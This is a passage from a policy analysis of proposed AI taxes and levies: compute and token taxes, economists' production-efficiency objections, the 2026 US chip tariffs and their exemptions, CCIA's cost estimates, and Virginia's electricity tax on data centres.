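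A fee based on these measures would probably track danger more closely than a fee on parameters or FLOP. But the government would need skilled examiners with access to unreleased models, and supporters of levies had hoped to do without them.

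## A general tax on computing power or AI output

A government that taxes all AI computing, or everything AI produces, at one rate doesn't have to judge models. This idea, usually called a compute tax, spread in 2026 from academic papers to opinion pages and bills in Congress. Most of its supporters worry about revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, so if AI replaced many workers, the government would lose income just as more people needed its help. Taxes on AI companies' profits wouldn't fill the gap yet. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

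Many economists dislike the idea. Their arguments matter for safety too, because people also use them against taxes meant to slow AI down.

### Stocks and flows

Most of the debate relies on a framework from *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026). It separates taxes on a stock, such as the chips and data centres a company owns, from taxes on a flow, such as the AI services it sells. For example, a stock tax might charge the owner 5% of the value of its chips every year, while a flow tax might add 5% to the price of a chatbot subscription.

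Which one makes sense depends on how far AI has changed the economy. In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, AI does much of the work but people still do the consuming. Taxes on wages then raise less and less. The most they can raise, as a share of everything the economy produces, is:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% when capital gets a third of income and under 10% when it gets nine-tenths.

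Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly by taxing consumption, since the owners of AI will spend some of their income. A flow tax on AI services sold to consumers would fit this plan. They would use a stock tax only as a supplement, for example if high sales taxes pushed too many sales onto the black market.

In the hypothetical second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Taxes on human consumption would miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much of a crop to harvest. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

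Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital, which grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the total raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and leaves $115.2 trillion. A 20% tax raises $24 trillion but leaves only $96 trillion, so the capital shrinks. Nine years later, the 4% tax would raise more each year than the 20% tax. The exact rate depends on the assumptions, and it rises to about 11% if people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later.

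| Tax | What the government charges for | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Owning chips and data centres | Mainly the second stage |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly the second stage |
| Token tax | AI output sold to consumers | First stage |
| Digital services tax | AI subscriptions and similar services | First stage |
| Robot services tax | Robot cleaning, care and so on, sold to consumers | First stage |

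Korinek and Lockwood care mostly about whether the buyer is a consumer or a business, and less about whether the tax falls on a stock or a flow. An hour of rented computing time is a flow, but if a drug company rents it to design a medicine, they would leave it untaxed for the same reason they would leave a chip untaxed.

The paper also considers taxes only as a way to raise money, according to a footnote on its first page. It leaves out taxes that make companies pay for harm to others, and gives existential risk as an example of such harm.

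### Why economists leave business inputs untaxed

Korinek and Lockwood's preference for taxing consumers comes from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax the things people consume, not the things businesses buy to make them. Economists call this production efficiency.

One problem with taxing business inputs is that the tax can compound. Suppose a chip maker, a cloud company, an AI developer and a drug company each add $100 of value to a drug. The government takes 10% of every sale, and each company passes the whole tax on to its customer.

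| Sale | Price without tax | Price with 10% on every sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $100 | $110 |
| Computing time | $200 | $231 |
| AI service | $300 | $364 |
| Drug | $400 | $511 |

The patient pays 28% more, although the tax rate is 10%. A tax on the last sale alone would raise the price to $440. A company that did all four jobs itself would also charge $440, because it would make only one taxable sale. The tax would therefore favour Google, which designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, over a start-up that has to buy from others at each step.

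A compute tax doesn't compound like this if the government collects it only once. If only the chips carried the 10% tax, the drug would cost $410. Albrecht writes that a 10% tariff on car parts can become a 30% tax on the finished car, and that a compute tax compounds in the same way, though perhaps less severely. For a 10% tax to reach 30%, the government would have to tax the same value about three times.

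More generally, a tax on inputs leads companies to produce things in a more expensive way. Suppose the drug company can test a set of molecules with $100 of computing time or $108 of laboratory work. A 10% compute tax raises the price of computing to $110, so the company chooses the laboratory. Society uses $8 more in labour and materials to get the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would have left computing the cheaper method.

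The theorem holds only if the government can tax consumer goods at whatever rates it likes and production does not harm outsiders in ways that prices do not reflect. These are strong conditions, and both are in doubt for AI.

### The critics and the reply from Peter McCluskey

Albrecht, an economist, uses production efficiency as the main argument against a compute tax. Computing goes into weather forecasts, fraud detection and medical imaging, so the tax would make all of them more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood made the same point in a plainer summary of their work. A compute tax, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) wrote in *The future of tax policy*, would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the summary discloses.)

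Albrecht adds that taxes on capital tend to hurt workers. If investors can easily move their money elsewhere, they will build fewer data centres until the after-tax return recovers. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. Albrecht also doubts that a compute tax would raise much revenue. Spending on compute is small relative to the whole economy, so raising a large sum would require a very high rate, and the economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate.

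The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued more broadly against such a tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* in June 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035, and ITIF argues that a tax would discourage companies from adopting one of the few technologies that could raise this figure. ITIF also expects developers to respond to an American tax by building in Brazil, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates, so the tax would not slow AI worldwide.

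ITIF also argues that the tax base is safe and that mass unemployment is very unlikely. Labour gets about 57% of national income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. This is good evidence that earlier machines didn't ruin the tax base, but it does little to answer supporters of the tax, who expect AI to break the pattern.

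Even some people who want heavier taxes on capital doubt that a special AI tax is the right approach. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect such a tax to slow AI adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. They would instead reform taxes on capital in general, because the law already taxes capital more lightly than wages.

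Peter McCluskey, who had proposed a tax on GPUs and similar hardware, replied to Albrecht on the blog Bayesian Investor. He accepts that the tax is inefficient, but thinks Albrecht is describing the best tax for normal times. McCluskey worries that a sudden loss of jobs could cut revenue, raise welfare spending and push the government into a debt crisis. He would first introduce a 30% value-added tax, a 2% tax on land values and a 35% corporate tax. He estimates that these would still leave a gap of about a trillion dollars, and would use a temporary compute tax to help fill it.

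McCluskey is right that production efficiency doesn't rule out such a tax. The production efficiency theorem assumes a government that can raise its consumption taxes, but the government in McCluskey's argument has already raised them as far as the black market allows. Korinek and Lockwood also allow for taxes on capital in that situation, so their framework, which Albrecht relies on, partly supports McCluskey.

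Raising enough money is a bigger difficulty. A trillion dollars is 20 times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A compute tax could raise close to that much only if AI had become a much larger part of the economy. McCluskey has that future in mind, but Albrecht was not writing about it.

McCluskey responds to the concern about relocation by arguing that data centres take years to move and that some must stay near their users to respond quickly. This is a reasonable defence of a short emergency tax on AI services, but a weaker one for a tax on training, which can happen far from any customer in any country with enough spare chips.

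### Taxing tokens

On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill to tax AI output. According to Casar's office, AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care.

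One of the sponsors said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that using the higher of the two amounts stops companies from lowering their tax bills by redefining a token. Asked about economists' objection to taxing business inputs, the sponsor said that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a sensible reason for taxing AI use rather than profits, but it doesn't make the tax less costly for businesses.

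The bill would be an odd safety measure, because a company that released a dangerous model while unemployment was low would pay the low rate. The rule for models whose weights anyone can download would also be hard to apply. A company using such a model would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so tax officials would have to find out why the company employed fewer people.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax that is closer to Korinek and Lockwood's advice. The tax would add a percentage to the price customers pay for tokens. Business customers and small AI companies would be exempt.

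The tax would go to the country where the customer lives. If someone in Greece used a model running in Texas, Greece would collect the tax. A company therefore couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre, and countries without AI companies of their own would get some revenue. Irwin and colleagues expect resistance from the United States, which threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services. They suggest that groups of countries act together.

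Much of their paper is about cheating. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check for this in three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reports with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, officials charge a standard amount based on normal use of that type of model. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way. If a typical request takes 1,000 tokens and a developer reports 400, it pays for 1,000.
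3. If officials can't set a reliable standard amount, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its answers.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now every audit would need the third and most intrusive step. Even that step would not cover companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. For those companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which Sastry and colleagues had also discussed.

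A tax on AI output might need less auditing if it is a percentage of the customer's bill. Officials would then mainly need to know how much money the company received, which sales-tax offices already check. Token counts matter much more if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if customers pay a flat monthly fee. People who use a free chatbot pay no bill, so a percentage tax would miss them.

The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on computing operations, or FLOP. Regulators already use training compute as a rough measure of risk, and Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. They still prefer tokens as a measure of the work AI takes over. If a developer improves a model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, the FLOP tax falls by half, while the token tax stays the same.

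The tax on operations looks better for safety, despite this flaw. It can cover training and developers' internal use of their models, neither of which involves a sale to a consumer. A token count is also an unstable measure of danger, since a 2026 model can do far more with a thousand tokens than a 2023 model can. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

### Why Faivre and Cen favour taxes

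Faivre and Cen base their case for AI taxes less on economic theory than on what governments are able to do. They argue that such taxes could discourage harmful activity, move money to the people AI hurts, and pay for oversight.

In the United States, a tax can pass the Senate with fewer votes than a licensing law would normally need. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. This matters after a year in which the Secure AI Act and the talks on a stronger bill both stalled in the Senate, although a tax would still need majority support.

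Budget reconciliation would also limit the wider plan, because Senate rules let members remove provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A simple majority could tax compute and probably give some of the money to a testing centre, but it would have trouble using the same bill to make developers submit to the tests.

Tax offices have other advantages over a new AI regulator. They already have auditors, records for checking companies' claims, and powers to collect what companies owe. Companies can hire ordinary accountants to help them comply. Legislators can adjust the rate, exempt small firms or offer credits for good behaviour. A tax on a measurable quantity, such as electricity, also avoids arguments about what counts as AI or as a safe model.

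That last advantage disappears once legislators want to tax only AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether it matters if the model is free to download. They expect companies to restructure or relabel their products to stay outside any definition. Albrecht has the same worry about a GPU that renders a video game. One of Faivre and Cen's answers is to rely on a company's advertising. If the company tells customers that it sells AI, all its data-centre use could be taxable.

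Another option is to lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety tests. This would fix the biggest weakness of a levy, which is that careful and careless developers pay the same. But someone would have to choose the tests, update them and watch for cheating, so the tax office would need much the same experts as a licensing office.

Paying for oversight is the most convincing of the three uses. Congress gave CAISI, the government's testing centre, up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A tax of 0.02% on OpenAI's compute budget would raise that amount. Faivre and Cen point out that tobacco companies already pay fees that support their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. The law would have to reserve the money for this purpose, since Congress could otherwise spend it on anything.

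Faivre and Cen also list many drawbacks. A tax can slow innovation and send investment abroad. Companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates, so the final law may favour the firms it was meant to restrain. A flat rate can also charge the wrong amount, since using a gallon of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. Some companies will pay the tax without changing what they do. Faivre and Cen think putting a price on privacy violations and discrimination may be wrong in principle, because it implies that a company may violate people's rights if it pays enough.

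They have no good way to price catastrophic risk, which helps explain why they see taxes as a complement to other rules. For dangers from large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, which would take money from the companies that gain most. Such a tax wouldn't reward a company for making its model safer, and at present it would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no profits to tax.

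### Whether the objections apply to a tax on risk

The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters of a compute tax into those who want to slow AI down and those who want to replace lost revenue. It rejects both positions and quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with steel against the first. But Korinek and Lockwood had set aside the question of harm to outsiders, and their summary of standard tax theory recommends taxing activities that cause such harm.

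A corrective tax is meant to cause the kind of change in behaviour that makes a revenue tax wasteful. A government can leave steel untaxed and still make a steelworks pay for its smoke. The drug company that chose between $100 of computing and $108 of laboratory work wasted $8 when a tax led it to choose the laboratory. But if the computing also caused $15 of expected harm to other people, its full cost would be $115, and a corrective tax that moved the company to the laboratory would save society $7.

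Production efficiency is therefore a reason against a general tax, but it doesn't rule out a tax on risk. Testing molecules for a known drug probably adds nothing to the danger of an uncontrollable model. A flat compute tax would charge for it anyway, wasting money in every such case. Since frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, much of the tax would fall on uses that nobody considers a catastrophic risk.

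Economists can also have good reasons to depart from production efficiency. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that, when redistributing income is costly, governments should tax technologies that replace workers, so that companies invest more in ones that make workers more productive. Their argument concerns jobs and no longer applies once labour has lost most of its value, but it shows that Korinek, a leading critic of compute taxes, doesn't treat production efficiency as an absolute rule.

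Albrecht's point about high rates matters for a corrective tax, but his point about low revenue doesn't, because such a tax may succeed by shrinking its own base. If each 1% increase in the price of compute reduced purchases by 1%, a 1% tax on OpenAI's $50 billion budget would raise about $500 million and cost the economy about $2.5 million in lost value. A 20% tax would raise about $8 billion and cost about $1 billion, or 25 times as much lost value per dollar raised. A small levy to pay for inspectors would therefore cost the economy little, but one big enough to slow development noticeably would be expensive and would need strong evidence of danger to justify it.

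Relocation is a more serious problem for a tax meant to reduce risk than for one meant to raise revenue. If a data centre moves to the Gulf, the United States loses some money, but any strain on the local power supply goes with it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous to Americans if it is trained abroad, and it is harder for American inspectors to examine. ITIF's claim that a tax would leave the global pace of AI unchanged is probably too strong, because moving takes time and money, but it is the objection that supporters of a safety levy most need to answer.

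The changes that would satisfy economists would also remove most of the safety benefit. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers and AI development, leaving consumer chatbots to be taxed. They would also tax chip makers' monopoly profits, because this wouldn't reduce the number of chips sold, but for the same reason it wouldn't slow AI development. A legislature that wanted both revenue and safety would do better with an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services and a separate charge on the largest training runs, set at a rate it could defend with evidence of harm.

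## US tariffs on AI chips

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on some imported AI chips since 15 January 2026, but American data centres pay almost none of it. President Trump's administration has also considered a much wider tariff that data centres would have to pay. Officials designed both tariffs to bring chipmaking to the United States, not to make AI safer, but the tariffs still provide some evidence of what a levy on AI hardware would cost and who would avoid paying it.

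### The January 2026 proclamation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security without a vote in Congress, once the Commerce Department has investigated them. Trump signed the proclamation imposing the chip tariff on 14 January and it took effect the next day, whereas the licensing bills have been stalled in the Senate for months. A president can cancel such a tariff just as quickly.

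The proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) justifies the tariff by citing dependence on foreign factories. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The commerce secretary recommended starting with a tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips during trade negotiations, followed by a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives the same reason and doesn't mention the safety of AI models.

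Two numbers determine whether a chip falls under the tariff. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The other is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The tariff applies to chips in either of two bands:

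- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The table applies these bands to four well-known chips, using their makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | In a taxed band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
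| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H200, but the tariff does not apply to it because its performance is above the bands' upper limit. A levy meant to slow the development of dangerous models could use the same kind of performance test, but it would have no upper limit.

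### Why American data centres pay so little

An H200 is exempt from the tariff if its importer plans to use it in the United States for one of seven purposes: data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. The commerce secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

Some definitions are generous. A "startup" is any "emerging growth company", a securities-law category that can include companies with annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. Research and development includes improving prototypes and new processes, so a developer could argue that it covers much of model training.

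The definition of a data centre favours large sites, because a site qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $4.4 billion. If an H200 costs $30,000, a hyperscaler building a 500-megawatt site would pay no tariff on it, but an established cloud company filling a 20-megawatt hall would owe $7,500 per chip unless it qualified for another exemption. Startups are exempt, so the rule is hardest on medium-sized companies.

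Because of the exemptions, importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the US in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). At 25%, they would have owed $35.8 billion.

Importers declare the intended use themselves. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that the instructions don't specify how importers should prove it, although customs officials require documents for similar exemptions on farm machinery. A chip's use can also change after import. A company might import one for research and use it to serve paying customers a month later. Any safety levy that exempted harmless uses, such as weather forecasting, would have the same problem.

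### The government's share of chip sales to China

Most of the chips taxed under the tariff are bound for China. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China certain AI chips less advanced than their best. It reversed the decision in July but held back the export licences. On 6 August Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed with Trump to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from these sales, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. Trump had asked for 20%. AMD also agreed to pay 15%. One Wall Street firm expected the arrangement to raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington.

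The Constitution forbids export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government could call the payments of 15% of revenue voluntary, but the Tax Policy Center doubts that a payment is voluntary if a company can't get a licence without it. Calling the payments a fee might not help either. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't charge exporters a harbour tax of 0.125% of their cargo's value, because the charge didn't match their use of the harbours. A charge of 15% of revenue would be hard to defend as the cost of processing a licence.

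The January tariff collects the money at a different point. By then Trump had said that licences for the H200 and similar chips would depend on the United States receiving 25% of the sales. The chips come from factories outside the United States and could go straight to China, but a new export rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them first. White & Case describes the resulting route:

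1. The chips enter the United States, where the importer owes 25% because they aren't for an exempt use.
2. A laboratory tests them.
3. The Commerce Department grants an export licence and the chips leave for China.

An importer who re-exports goods can often get the tariff refunded, which is called drawback. The proclamation doesn't allow drawback. Otherwise, the government might have to return the money as soon as the chips left the country.

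The Constitution allows import tariffs, so the new arrangement has a better chance in court than the old one. A challenger could still argue that a non-refundable tariff on goods that are only passing through the country is in effect an export tax. Nvidia and AMD are the most obvious challengers, but they have little reason to contest a payment that keeps a large market open to them.

The 25% levy on licensed sales of H200 chips to China is the closest the United States has come to taxing an AI danger, because the government had earlier restricted such sales on national security grounds. The example is not encouraging, because a Chinese military laboratory can do the same things with an H200 whether or not the seller paid the levy, and officials who expect revenue from each sale have a reason to approve more of them. Any protection comes from the licence, which is granted only if the buyer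 has adequate security procedures and the United States has enough chips of its own.

### Plans for a wider tariff

The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The report was still unpublished on 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

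That week Politico reported that the administration was preparing a tariff that could cover data-centre servers, laptops and games consoles. Companies could import some chips tariff-free, with the number depending on how much US manufacturing capacity they promised to build, according to The Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* (2026). Rates and import caps might also vary by country and by the size of each country's leading chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that the data-centre exemption might end.

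Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in general terms on 2 September that companies producing in the United States wouldn't pay tariffs and that the rest should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). But the exemption was still under review on 23 October, when the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, published *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

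A second set of tariffs could come from Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies, including China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had policies leading to excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). Mexico, where companies assemble many AI servers, is not included for now (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The proposed maximum tariff for Taiwan is 15% (Newsroom America, 2026, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*), with a fallback of up to 25% (三立新聞網, *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*).

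This proposal also leaves out most AI hardware. The Taiwanese journalist Luo (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, found servers, processors, memory and network switches on Taiwan's list of exempt goods. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would therefore enter tariff-free, while an American factory that imported power supplies to build racks would have to pay the tariff on them, even though the policy is meant to encourage American manufacturing.

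Even for data centres, tariffs would add only a modest cost. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt. If half of that were spent on imported parts subject to a 15% tariff, the total cost of a one-gigawatt site would rise by about $1 billion, or 2%.

| Measure | Effect on American data centres | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January tariff under Section 232 | Large AI sites exempt | In force |
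| Wider tariff under Section 232 | Could cover chips and servers | Under discussion, apparently no decision |
| Tariffs under Section 301 | Servers and chips from Taiwan exempt, many power and cooling parts not | Proposed, with hearings from 25 January 2027 |

### What a 25% tariff would add to the cost

The table applies a 25% tariff to Epoch's and Bernstein's estimates for a gigawatt of data centre. It assumes that all the taxed equipment is imported and that the buyer pays the full tariff.

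| What the 25% tariff covers | Taxed value | Tariff | Increase in construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only (Bernstein) | $14 billion | $3.5 billion | 7% |
| GPUs, memory and storage (Bernstein) | $25 billion | $6.3 billion | 13% |
| Complete racks (Bernstein) | $32 billion | $8 billion | 17% |
| Servers and network equipment (Epoch) | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | 17% |

The tariff is a larger share of yearly costs than of upfront costs, because chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings. Using Epoch's conversion factor, $7.5 billion at purchase is equivalent to about $1.8 billion a year, or 21% of the yearly cost of running a gigawatt site. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, this added cost would set back a developer with a fixed budget by about three weeks.

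The seller might absorb part of the tariff. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year, so a chip it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If Nvidia cut the price to $80, a 25% tariff would bring the buyer's price back to $100, and Nvidia would still make a gross profit of about $55. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same chip abroad for $100, so it would have little reason to offer American buyers a discount. A tariff that applied in only one country would probably cost buyers there more than the same tariff applied everywhere.

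Because the tariff is charged by value, it also rises as hardware gets more expensive. CCIA reports that the United States imported 9% fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, but their average value rose three and a half times. Over that period, a fixed fee per unit would have fallen by more than two-thirds as a share of the price.

### CCIA's estimate

The most detailed forecast of how companies would respond is CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026). CCIA has an interest in the result because its members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Economists outside the industry don't seem to have published a comparable estimate, but readers can check much of CCIA's arithmetic.

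The first step is to calculate the tariff as a share of construction costs. CCIA takes 78% of data-centre spending to be computing equipment, of which the United States imports 80%. With a 25% tariff, the effective tax is:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

This looks reasonable. Epoch's figures imply that hardware is 68% of the cost, which would make the tax 13.6%. But CCIA also cites census figures showing that the United States imports more than 95% of its servers, which would raise the tax.

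The next step is much less certain. CCIA divides the planned data centres into three groups and assumes that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030 a certain share of the spending in each group.

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Assumed loss | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI cloud companies that borrow | 30% | 40% | 12% |
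| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total is $450 billion over five years, or 20% of about $2.25 trillion. CCIA converts this into a loss of $90 billion a year in economic output and 243,000 jobs at risk.

The key assumption is the elasticity, the percentage by which investment falls for each 1% increase in cost. CCIA doesn't state one, but a 20% fall after a 15.6% tax implies about 1.3. CCIA gives reasons for its assumptions, such as the thin profits of developers who rely on loans, but no data on how companies reacted to similar cost increases. If those developers cut spending by 20% instead of 40%, the yearly loss would fall from $90 billion to $63 billion.

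CCIA's results for milder tariffs don't fit its explanation very well. It argues that a high tariff would eliminate most of the expected profit on some projects, so they would not go ahead. If so, investment should respond more strongly to a high tariff than to a low one, but CCIA's estimates imply the opposite.

| Tariff | Effective tax | Yearly loss | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 1.3 |
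| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 1.6 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 1.7 |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 1.9 |

CCIA's conversion of lost investment into lost economic output also looks too high for projects that move abroad. By its figures, about 62 cents of every dollar spent on a data centre goes on imported equipment, leaving 38 cents for the American economy. CCIA raises this to 65 cents by adding the profit that American companies such as Nvidia make on chips built overseas, but Nvidia would still earn that profit if the data centre went to Canada. CCIA then multiplies by 1.7 to include spending by suppliers and workers, which gives a loss of about $1.10 per dollar. Without the added profit, the loss would be 64 cents.

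Equipment shortages may also mean that total construction falls by less than CCIA expects. CCIA cites a report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delays because of strained supply chains. If one developer cancels a project when equipment is scarce, another can buy the chips sooner.

In October CCIA doubled its estimate to $180 billion a year, with $900 billion of investment and 474,000 jobs at risk. The effective tax rate was still 15.6%, and most of the increase came from companies' larger building plans for 2027 to 2031.

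CCIA's $450 billion figure combines cancelled, delayed and relocated projects, which is its biggest gap for assessing safety. Cancelling a data centre might reduce the compute available for dangerous models, but relocating it would not. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much a tariff would slow AI development.

CCIA's assumptions suggest that a flat tariff can favour the largest companies, because those with plenty of cash would find it easier to pay. About 80% of planned spending would remain, and hyperscalers' share of it would rise from 60% to 67.5%, while the share from developers who borrow would fall from 30% to 22.5%.

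### Who gets an exemption

Supporters of levies hope to avoid the favouritism that critics expect from expert certifiers. The 2018 and 2019 tariffs on Chinese goods are a useful test because companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude particular products. Officials considered whether a product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial plans. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that USTR had denied 87% of about 53,000 requests.

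*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak, Grace Lee and colleagues, examined which companies won tariff exemptions. Companies that had donated to Republican politicians before Trump took office in 2017 were more likely to get them, while those that had supported Democrats were less likely to. This is consistent with the administration rewarding its political supporters. The study can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, but if donors did better only because they had better lawyers or understood Washington better, donations to Democrats should have helped too.

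The Tax Policy Center raised the same concern about the payments on sales to China, since a company could use its influence to get an exception that its competitors couldn't. The 15% rate came from a conversation between Trump and Huang, the kind of meeting that the head of a start-up is unlikely to get.

The January tariff leaves less room for favouritism than the 2018 system because most of its exemptions depend on published categories rather than individual requests. The wider tariff could give officials more discretion again. Suppose two companies each import a million chips at $1,000 apiece, with a 25% tariff. If one may import 800,000 tariff-free because it has promised to build a factory, it pays $50 million while the other pays $250 million. Officials would have to decide how many tariff-free chips to allow for each promise, and what to do if the factory opened late or never opened.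 A small AI developer can't promise a chip factory, though it might benefit indirectly by buying from a company that had.

This is strong evidence against the claim that levies avoid favouritism. Outsiders can at least measure an exemption, as Hsiao did with trade figures. The January tariff had seven exemptions on its first day, though a uniform levy with none would leave officials fewer favours to grant.

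CCIA wants to widen the tariff exemption for data centres by dropping its 100-megawatt minimum. This would help smaller operators compete with hyperscalers, but only by exempting every American data centre from the tariff.

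## Charging data centres for electricity and water

American states can't impose tariffs, but they can charge data centres for what they consume. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, began taxing their electricity in July 2026 and has also written rules on cooling water. Ohio's largest electric utility makes big data centres pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, even if they never use it. Officials were trying to balance budgets, hold down household bills and protect groundwater, not make AI models safer.

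### Virginia's electricity tax

The tax ended a dispute over the state budget. Senate Democrats wanted to repeal the industry's sales-tax exemption, but House Democrats and Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that this would amount to breaking a contract (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). Legislators went home in March without a budget. In June the Senate proposed a fee tied to data centres' emissions, which would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years. The two chambers then settled on a smaller, simpler tax.

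The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. A data centre with a steady load of 500 megawatts would owe:

500,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $48 million a year

The tax also covers electricity that operators generate themselves, so a company can't avoid it by installing gas turbines or solar panels. Utilities add the tax to the data centre's bill as a separate line and pass the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates them. Operators with their own generators pay the commission directly each month.

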